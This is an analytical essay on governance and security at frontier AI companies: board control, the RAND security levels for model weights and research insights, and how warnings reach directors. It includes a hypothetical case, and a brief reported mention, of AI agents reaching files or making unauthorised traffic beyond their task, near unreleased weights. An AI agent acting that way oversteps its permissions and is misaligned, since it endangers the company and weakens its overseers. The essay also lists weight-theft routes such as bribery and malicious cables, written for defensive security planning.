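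The argument has some force, since a pause achieves less when rivals are a few months behind. It also resembles Karnofsky's advice in 2023 that such promises should generally be non-binding. But Anthropic's board had the power to loosen the company's commitment, and it did so when the commitment was becoming hard to keep, which is when a binding rule is supposed to be useful. Nine months later, the company postponed pre-training because its chief executive judged that it should, and he could have decided otherwise.

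### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

The other large developers have nothing like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed people who can override them for the sake of a conflicting mission: OpenAI, Anthropic, and Ben & Jerry's.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, gives its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, shares with extra votes. Together they hold about half the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and controls most of its votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026.

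Founder control also occurs outside AI. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders' voting majority does not let them elect most of the board.

| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who decides on a release | Who can halt it | Who can remove the people who can halt it |
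|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The chief executive or a designate | The foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The foundation's board, which picks its own members |
| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Management, with no known rule that the board must approve | The board | The trust and the founders, each for their own seats |
| Google | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by Page and Brin | Management | Alphabet's board | Shareholders, as before |
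| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Management under Zuckerberg | The board, in law | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, through his votes | Management under Musk | The board, in law | Musk |

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive can replace the board, including one that halts a model against his wishes. If either chief executive were reckless, nobody inside his company could correct him.

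### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, doubt that bodies like the foundation and the trust are an improvement. They call the people who run them "guardians" and describe them as "agents without principals, answerable to nobody but themselves". Most critics of such guardians expect them to do too little, because they have no financial incentive to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors, business partners and employees with shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but warn that guardians may also do too much, and may defeat their own mission as well as harm investors. They call this combination "double trouble".

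The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then, in July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed. Several US states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, according to Fortune (2026), and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

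The directors tried to end the Israeli licensee's sales of the ice cream, but their attempt led Unilever in 2022 to give the licensee everything it needed to continue them permanently.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned in a stronger position, and some of the people reportedly most concerned with safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

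This argument is weaker for OpenAI than for Ben & Jerry's. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a stated aim, and the opposite clearly happened. Showing that OpenAI's directors made the company less safe would require knowing how safe it would have been if they had not fired Altman. Murati and Sutskever left in 2024, months after the crisis, and may have had other reasons. If the law firm's review was right, the directors acted because they had lost confidence in their chief executive, which is an ordinary reason for a board to dismiss one, and not because they were pursuing a safety mission too zealously.

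The end of the crisis also fits the standard critique. The directors used their strongest power, met resistance from staff and investors, and gave in within a week. I think the problem was poor preparation, not doing too much by acting or too little by failing to hold out.

The directors had not explained themselves to the staff, warned Microsoft or lined up a successor who would stay. A board that investors could dismiss would probably have consulted them first, which supports Fried and Reiter's point about accountability.

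They also acknowledge that they have only two cases of guardians whom investors could not remove, and that one of those arrangements worked quietly for two decades. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's insulated guardians are good for society. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is Anthropic's kill switch, which lets a super-majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. They acknowledge that this makes guardians less likely to do too much but more likely to do too little. How much this matters depends on how long a model has to stay off the market. Shareholders would hardly organise a super-majority vote over a six-week delay, but they might well do so over a two-year delay, when the lost revenue would be enormous and the model might be just as dangerous. Fried and Reiter add that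 guardians at one or two companies will achieve little if rivals without guardians take the business those companies give up.

### The Pentagon dispute

Governments, like investors and employees, can put pressure on a board. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work.

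Goldblatt treats this confrontation as a natural experiment. OpenAI had a more elaborate governance structure than Anthropic but "did not visibly resist" the government's demands, while Anthropic's leader was willing to risk the company. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction rather than to corporate form.

This episode is limited evidence because it involves only two companies, and the government treated them differently. It wanted to change Anthropic's existing terms, while OpenAI was negotiating its own agreement. Companies can also resist in private. Still, the episode counts against the idea that a better charter makes a company more willing to resist government pressure. No reported decision by Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation determined either outcome.

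Anthropic's structure made it easier for Amodei to act on his convictions. As a public benefit corporation, the company could legally give up revenue for its stated purpose, and no outside shareholder had the votes to replace him for doing so. An impatient board might have quickly removed a chief executive with the same beliefs. But the same structure would also have protected Amodei if he had agreed to everything the Pentagon asked.

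The dispute over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk went to the courts. Neither the company's convictions nor its governance structure had settled it. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

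## How companies protect models and research from theft

If a board holds back a model, the company has to protect it from theft, and how hard that is depends on who is trying to steal it. Ordinary precautions will stop an amateur with a few free days, but stopping a major power's intelligence service may take years of preparation and new kinds of hardware. RAND's 2024 study of model weights divides this range into five security levels, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many outside researchers now use as a common scale.

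### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers began by interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and compiling a list of 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They included an attack if somebody had already used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to become practical, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret. The list includes familiar attacks, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software, as well as bribery, blackmail, planting a spy among job applicants, and armed break-ins. Many of the attacks cost little. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

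The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for a single operation. Experts used a scale of 1 to 5 to score how likely each class was to succeed with each attack against an ordinary technology company. Any score above 1 meant the attack was feasible for that class, and RAND put the defences against it into the lowest security level where they were needed. Eight of the attacks are probably beyond the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company needs defences against them only if it wants to keep states out.

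| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
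| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, strict approved-software lists, four independent layers |
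| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. Higher levels require more layers of defence because state attackers may hold a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and a single flaw should not be enough to reach the weights. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its model through a forgotten second copy.

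RAND's scores give the odds for one operation, but a valuable model will attract many. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year across all their targets. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeded would be about one in three (1 − 0.98^20). The monthly rate of compromise, r in the earlier formula, therefore depends on how many attackers want the model as well as on the company's defences.

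### How the main measures work

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because model weights are so large. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the machines holding the weights can send out only 1 megabyte a second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security staff much longer to notice it. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, because an intruder who has taken over a server can change a limit set in its software. The experts disagreed heatedly about this measure, with some thinking it incredibly useful and others thinking it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Its value depends largely on how busy the model is, since a limit high enough to serve millions of customers may also let a thief copy the weights slowly.

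A machine with an approved-software list, or allowlist, runs only the programs on the list. Antivirus software, by contrast, lets a program run unless it recognises the program as harmful. An allowlist therefore blocks an intruder's new hacking tool even if nobody has seen it before. The intruder can still misuse a program that is on the list. Staff also have to wait for approval before trying new software, which researchers often want to do.

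A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action, such as accessing a model's weights, so one bribed engineer or one stolen password is not enough to steal the weights. The rule fails if the second person approves every request out of habit or is afraid to refuse the person asking.

Except when serving customers, companies at SL5 would keep weights on isolated hardware, which has no connection to the internet or the rest of the company's network. Even authorised staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. A model that answers customers has to be reachable from outside, so RAND recommended developing a device that holds the weights and lets out only the model's answers. Protection at SL4 relies partly on confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while working on it, so that an intruder elsewhere in the machine cannot simply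 read the weights.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. A few thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

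### Why know-how is harder to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same attacker classes to algorithmic insights, with the help of 20 experts. They listed 44 attack routes and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to match the levels for weights. Most of the routes come from the 2024 study, but six are new, including coaxing an insight out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees.

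The data limit described above would delay the theft of the weights by more than three weeks, but a 500-character description of a new training technique would get through in less than a thousandth of a second.

A company can confine its model weights to a few servers, which rules out attacks that depend on a copy on somebody's laptop. Research insights are harder to confine because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories, and many engineers need them to do their jobs. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from how a public model behaves. Insights can also leak through the company's own AI tools. For example, a coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may show an engineer ideas from a project they are not supposed to know about.

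The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, and former employees. These routes need little skill because they depend on mistakes by the company. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people through friendship, bribery, pressure, or careless talk.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information and access so that each person has only what the job requires. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with membership lists. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy who gets a job in one cannot read the others. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. (Compartments also hide problems from colleagues who might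 have raised the alarm.)

The two highest levels would change daily life at an AI company. At ISL4, staff could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit publications for review. They would also have to take holidays, partly so that irregularities could be found while they are away, and be screened when leaving a secure workspace. Those workspaces would have no wireless internet and no outside devices. The company would also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, although an AI developer could presumably run its own model internally.

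ISL5 would end remote work on the protected insights. Staff would need a government clearance or equivalent, would face further travel restrictions, and might live on site. The ban on belonging to two compartments could harm research more than the other measures, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought that physical protections such as radio shielding were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Few disputed that the highest levels of security were expensive, but the experts disagreed about whether a given company's insights justified the cost.

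A company can aim for different levels of security for its weights and its insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. This makes sense if the main danger is somebody running the finished model, but less sense if the likely thief is a state with plenty of chips and engineers, which could use the insights to build its own models.

### Where companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (Bearman, 2026) gives the most recent overall estimate, which put frontier AI companies at broadly SL3 in May. The essay appeared in *The Attack Surface*, a newsletter by the security team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Bearman gave no source for the overall figure but cited details from a risk report that Anthropic published in February. Anthropic already used approved-software lists, which are an SL4 measure. It also limited outgoing data through its network rather than through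 hardware, which is a step towards SL4. Bearman found less public detail about OpenAI, and pointed to several security lapses at Anthropic that spring.

A year earlier, in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, and so has had unusual contact with companies' security teams. But this was a personal estimate, and Thiergart pointed out that companies do not publish their levels. The two estimates are consistent with slow progress, though two people's impressions a year apart are a poor measure of it.

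Anthropic's description of its main security standard, ASL-3, suggests a similar level of security. In its 2025 policy, the company said the standard should protect it against most attackers, but excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excluded employees who can request access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 required less in that respect.

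All of these estimates predate the changes companies made in the second half of 2026. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August, and Anthropic postponed pre-training in November partly to protect its weights better. Attackers have also improved. RAND defined its attacker classes by people and money, but Bearman argues that the best models may now rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If so, a criminal group with a good model could attempt what once took a hundred specialists, and SL3 measures would protect a company less than they would have in 2024.

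### What the companies have promised

Each of the three leading developers has published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and security it must have. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (the version that took effect in July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

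| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that trigger stronger security | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; automating AI research | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, and speeding up or automating AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or self-improvement |
| Security required | ASL-3 or better for weapons; about SL4 for the more dangerous capabilities, as a recommendation to the whole industry | SL2 with extra measures for misuse; SL3 or SL4 for AI research | A "High" standard of OpenAI's own; no "Critical" standard in the 2025 text |
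| Internal models | Covered | Covered, but a full assessment is due only before external release | Explicitly covered during development at the Critical level |
| Allowance for competition | No promise to reach the industry recommendations alone | Security may be adequate if it matches that of similar models | May lower safeguards if a rival does without them, on conditions |

Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every company should do. If its models could replace all of its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation doubled the pace of AI progress, it recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4, along with controls on misuse that bind even a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans at that stage to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, collect logs of all critical development work, and have AI systems search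 those logs for threats. These steps could be valuable, but Anthropic does not promise to have SL4 in place when its models reach the threshold. The goals in its security roadmap are "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress publicly.

Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that could help with biological weapons, plus measures such as background checks and a dedicated insider-risk team, because it thinks the people who would gain most from that help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the model. That reasoning is weaker if a skilled gang steals the model and sells or publishes it. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and does not think the benefits of higher security would justify the harm to innovation. It recommends SL4 only for a model that could fully automate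 the work of any of its AI research teams. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to RAND's lists of measures, so an outsider cannot check its progress item by item.

OpenAI's policy is the hardest to describe precisely because the company has been rewriting it. A model reaches one of the policy's Critical thresholds if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 text left open how the company would respond to Critical capabilities, and in May 2026 Bearman still found the extra security measures vague or missing.

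On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. That month it paused training that included its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began work on a new version of its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any such run continues, but the company was still working on the rules. OpenAI has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking, as the UK AI Security Institute noted in December.

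Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all make some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches the protection that others give to similar models. If every company applied that test, none would ever have to improve first. OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter. It lets the company lower its safeguards only if it has confirmed that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them, and if lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain better protected than the rival. Even so, if the rival's protection were very weak, OpenAI could lower its own a long way. Anthropic, by contrast, has a set of commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

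### What the board has to decide

The two RAND studies describe what each security level would take, without recommending one for any particular company. A head of security can explain what SL4 requires, but deciding whether to try to keep out foreign intelligence services means judging how dangerous the company's models are and how much risk it may impose on the public. The board should make that judgement, because most later decisions depend on it.

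Some of the SL4 measures would be hard to introduce without the board. RAND wants companies at that level to vet their investors and others in positions of influence, and to give the security team the power to refuse compromises other departments ask for. A security chief who blocks a product launch for security reasons will need the board's support.

Directors also set the security budget. RAND warns against the common method of estimating what an attack would cost and spending enough to make it uneconomic. A state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them on the next target for very little, so the full cost of developing an attack overstates how much the expense will deter that state.

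Boards may find it harder to decide how much delay to accept than how much money to spend. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). At SL5, a company would leave an important system broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it. If the board does not set a limit on delay in advance, managers will probably set it themselves by granting exceptions one at a time. Bearman advises companies to survey their staff before tightening the rules. This also makes sense for security, since researchers who find the rules unbearable can leave for a rival and take the company's insights with them.

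Finally, the board has to set a deadline early. RAND estimated in 2024 that some measures against the strongest states might not be ready until about 2029. Thiergart's group said in 2025 that it wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. Shielded buildings, cleared staff and trustworthy suppliers all take a long time to arrange. The thresholds in the safety policies specify when a company needs a level of security, but by then it may be years too late to start. A company can remove unnecessary access and fix known weaknesses during a six-week delay in training, but it can hardly build an isolated data centre in that time. Directors can reduce this problem by paying for the slow parts now and leaving the most disruptive rules until a model requires them.

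Outsiders cannot easily tell whether directors make these choices. Google DeepMind's policy leaves the acceptance of risk to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the policy, calls its governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Stricter security for risky internal models

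Raising a whole company to SL4 would be slow and expensive, so Bearman proposes starting with the internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. Companies would jointly commit to protecting these models against standard operations by leading state groups, which is roughly SL4. Bearman calls this "differential security".

The proposal covers several kinds of model besides the unreleased successor to a public one. Companies keep versions without safeguards for testing, versions fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities, and "model organisms" trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. Some internal models have access to the systems that train and run other models. A company might never test a small research version of a public model, so nobody would know whether it had crossed a threshold in the safety policy. Bearman therefore wants each company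 to keep a full inventory and screen every entry automatically. Staff would then examine the risky models, asking what a thief could do with each one, what the model can reach inside the company, and what would happen if it acted against the company.

The case for tight security is strongest for models that are more capable than anything on the market. It is weaker for a copy of a public model that differs only in lacking safeguards, because a thief can train the refusals out of the public version, so the company would have to guard both. In practice, a few dozen people can work with a model organism in a locked room, but a model that writes much of the company's code has to be used outside it.

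The main objection to strong security, for internal models or any others, is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its commitment to pause training, and gives it again for not promising to follow its industry recommendations alone. Google DeepMind likewise thinks that its recommended security levels will have "limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. Thiergart, who wants SL5, agrees that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in government would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that US security clearances are too slow for them.

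When several companies have equally capable models, strong security at one of them does little to stop thieves from getting the capability, because they will go to the company with the worst security. Security matters much more at a company whose model is ahead of all the others. No rival has an equivalent to steal, so the developer's own security determines whether the capability spreads, at least until competitors catch up.

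Slower research also reduces a company's lead less than a theft would. In a hypothetical example, a company is three months ahead and accepts security that slows its research by 20 per cent, while its closest rival keeps its pace. The company loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after 15 months, but it would catch up the same day if it stole the weights. A company that expects a serious theft attempt within the year therefore cannot rely on weak security to stay ahead, though one that expects no attempt would still prefer the faster pace.

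Bearman wants companies to make joint commitments because these would remove much of the disadvantage. The companies would need some way to check on one another, since each will suspect the others of doing less than they promised. But a company cannot easily prove how secure it is without revealing details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's conditional commitments face the same difficulty because they take effect only when the company is confident about what its rivals are doing.

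## How directors learn about risks and security failures

A company's directors have a right to see the security details that it hides from rivals, but in practice they mostly see what managers show them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes an information gap between the board, which is legally responsible for overseeing risk, and the executives who handle risk every day. Executives may tell part-time directors what they think the board wants to hear. A warning also loses detail each time someone summarises it for the next person up, so directors can be misinformed even when nobody lies.

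### One warning on its way to the board

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company notices that an AI agent, which her team uses to tidy up code, has been opening files on a server that holds an unreleased model's weights. The agent's account has permission, because somebody gave it broad access months ago, but its task gave it no reason to look there. (The example and its timings are hypothetical.)

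The engineer tells her team lead the next day. She has the exact times and file names, and she suspects the agent was looking for something. The lead has a deadline and relies on the agent, so he may remove the extra permission and close the matter. That would usually be the right decision, which makes the habit hard to break. Similarly, in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from their test agents but missed its significance.

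If the lead passes the warning on, the security team receives a ticket about an account with too much access. The ticket waits a week and the investigation takes two more, by which time some of the evidence may be gone. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample audit finding in which routine deletion had wiped data before investigators could examine it. The analyst finds no sign that any weights left the network and rates the incident "medium". The form has no field for the engineer's suspicion, so the analyst leaves it out.

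A week later, the head of security tells a senior executive that the team found twelve accounts with excessive access this quarter and has fixed eleven. The agent's account is one of the eleven. The executive decides what goes to the board and can easily justify leaving this out because the problem looks solved. A lawyer may also have warned that board papers can be disclosed in a lawsuit.

The board's risk committee meets once a quarter, so a warning that arrives at a random time waits about six and a half weeks on average. The directors then see a chart showing that account security has gone from amber to green. They could have kept AI agents away from the weights or postponed the next training run, but nobody has given them a reason to consider either. By then, about ten and a half weeks have passed since the engineer noticed the problem, more than half of them spent waiting for the meeting.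 That wait is also the easiest delay to remove. The company could require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day about any unexplained access to weights.

The warning could also have been lost at any of four steps, because the engineer, the lead, the security team and the executive each had to pass it on. If each does so 80 per cent of the time, the warning reaches the committee in 41 per cent of cases (0.8^4). A second route, from the engineer through an internal auditor to the committee, would succeed 64 per cent of the time (0.8^2). If the two routes fail independently, at least one succeeds in about 79 per cent of cases. Often they would not be independent, because an engineer who is afraid of her boss may use neither.

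AI companies publish some of their reporting routes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went first to the two executives who decided on releases, then to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's evaluators send their report to the internal Safety Advisory Group. At Amazon, any result above a critical threshold goes to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president whose team develops the model.

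These routes carry the results of planned tests, but the engineer has only seen something odd, so she depends on her manager or on a channel for raising concerns. Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, and to send reports about that officer's own conduct to directors. Such channels work only if staff trust them. Three former OpenAI employees say the company fired them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

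### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

Former OpenAI directors say that the last step in reporting, from the chief executive to the board, failed. The best-known complaint is Helen Toner's, that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but other claims bear more directly on safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Sam Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

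Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given directors inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked (Engadget, *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*). Fortune (2024) reported an interview in which she accused him of "in some cases outright lying to the board". The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. OpenAI has said that he had no personal financial interest in it.

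Several of these people repeated their criticisms under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that she was not surprised that nobody had told her about ChatGPT's launch, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026, in The Verge). She had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that OpenAI's non-profit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

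Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a similar problem inside management. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth. If she is right, directors who had asked her about the review could have received a wrong answer that she believed.

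OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner in a 2024 statement that Slashdot reproduced. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, and he pointed to the law firm's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. That finding is about why the directors acted, not whether Altman had kept them informed, so Taylor's statement and Toner's could both be true.

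The three sworn accounts from Murati and the former directors agree on a good deal and deserve weight. But they are not fully independent, because the three witnesses worked together through the same crisis, and Murati now runs a competing company. Musk also owns a competitor, and his lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle what the board knew.

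Even if the former directors' account is accurate, replacing one executive would not have fully solved their problem, because almost all their information about safety reviews came through management. Toner found out about the two missing approvals only later, and a board cannot rely on one director's persistence to uncover such failures.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies try to close this gap by dividing risk management into three "lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would belong to each line at an AI company.

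The people who create a risk form the first line and are responsible for controlling it. At an AI company they include research leads, product managers and the executives above them. The second line consists of specialists, such as the risk and compliance teams, who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and it reports to the board rather than to management.

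A security team can easily end up in two lines. A team that runs the servers' access controls belongs with the teams that operate controls, but if it also writes the access policy and certifies that the company follows it, it is checking its own work. In the hypothetical case above, the analyst who rated the incident "medium" might be on the same team as the person who granted the agent's access.

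The three lines model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. Popularity is weak evidence that it works, and in 2022 Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk and noted that it had failed to prevent past scandals and crises. One common criticism is that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, because each group assumes another has dealt with the problem. Another is that the risk team may not realise it sees only what the product teams choose to show it.

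Internal audit partly answers the second criticism because auditors can investigate directly. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. In the engineer's case, an auditor could pull the original ticket, interview her, and ask what justified the "medium" rating. Staff can also take concerns directly to internal audit, which Schuett considers an advantage for sensitive matters because the information stays inside the company.

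Alphabet, Microsoft and other large technology companies already had internal audit teams in 2022, though these often neglected AI's risks to society. As of 2024, Schuett knew of no specialist frontier developer with such a team, but cautioned that companies might not publicise one or might call it something else.

### The December 2025 proposal for internal audit

Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, turned the idea into a practical design that divides the auditors' work into three levels.

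| Level | What the auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Fast, because attackers keep finding new ways round safeguards | High |
| System | Protection of weights, access to unreleased models, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
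| Governance | Who can approve or halt a release, how warnings travel upwards, whether the company follows its own safety policy | Slowest | Low |

Gomez and colleagues use the credit-reporting company Equifax to show why a company should not stop at governance audits, even though they are the cheapest kind. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, so an auditor who read only the policies would have found little wrong. But the company had left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them.

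A chief audit executive would lead the team and report directly to the board or one of its committees, which would approve the audit plan. In a sample plan, the auditors spend 100 days on how the company tests its models for hacking ability, 100 on its safety filters, and 80 on its response to incidents. The staff could be employees, outsiders or both. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can call on outside specialists, because the company can then restrict its most sensitive material to its own auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone.

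Professional standards call for auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need, but a frontier AI company has good reason to hesitate, because an auditor who can enter every compartment would be an attractive recruit for a foreign intelligence service. Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of information. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little risk, and auditors should see them freely. Descriptions of how controls work are more sensitive. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive still, because they show where the controls fail. Technical material, including logs, test results and the weights themselves, is the most dangerous to expose.

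Withholding sensitive information limits what auditors can conclude. Without interviews and incident records, they can say that a control looks well designed, but not that anybody uses it. Without technical access, they can say very little about a model. The proposal would let auditors see such material in closed rooms, for limited periods and under monitoring. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, time-limited access to the private reasoning of two of its models. An auditor who still cannot see enough should tell the board so and offer only "limited assurance". Directors should pay attention to that phrase, because when it describes the protection of the weights, it means that nobody independent has checked that protection.

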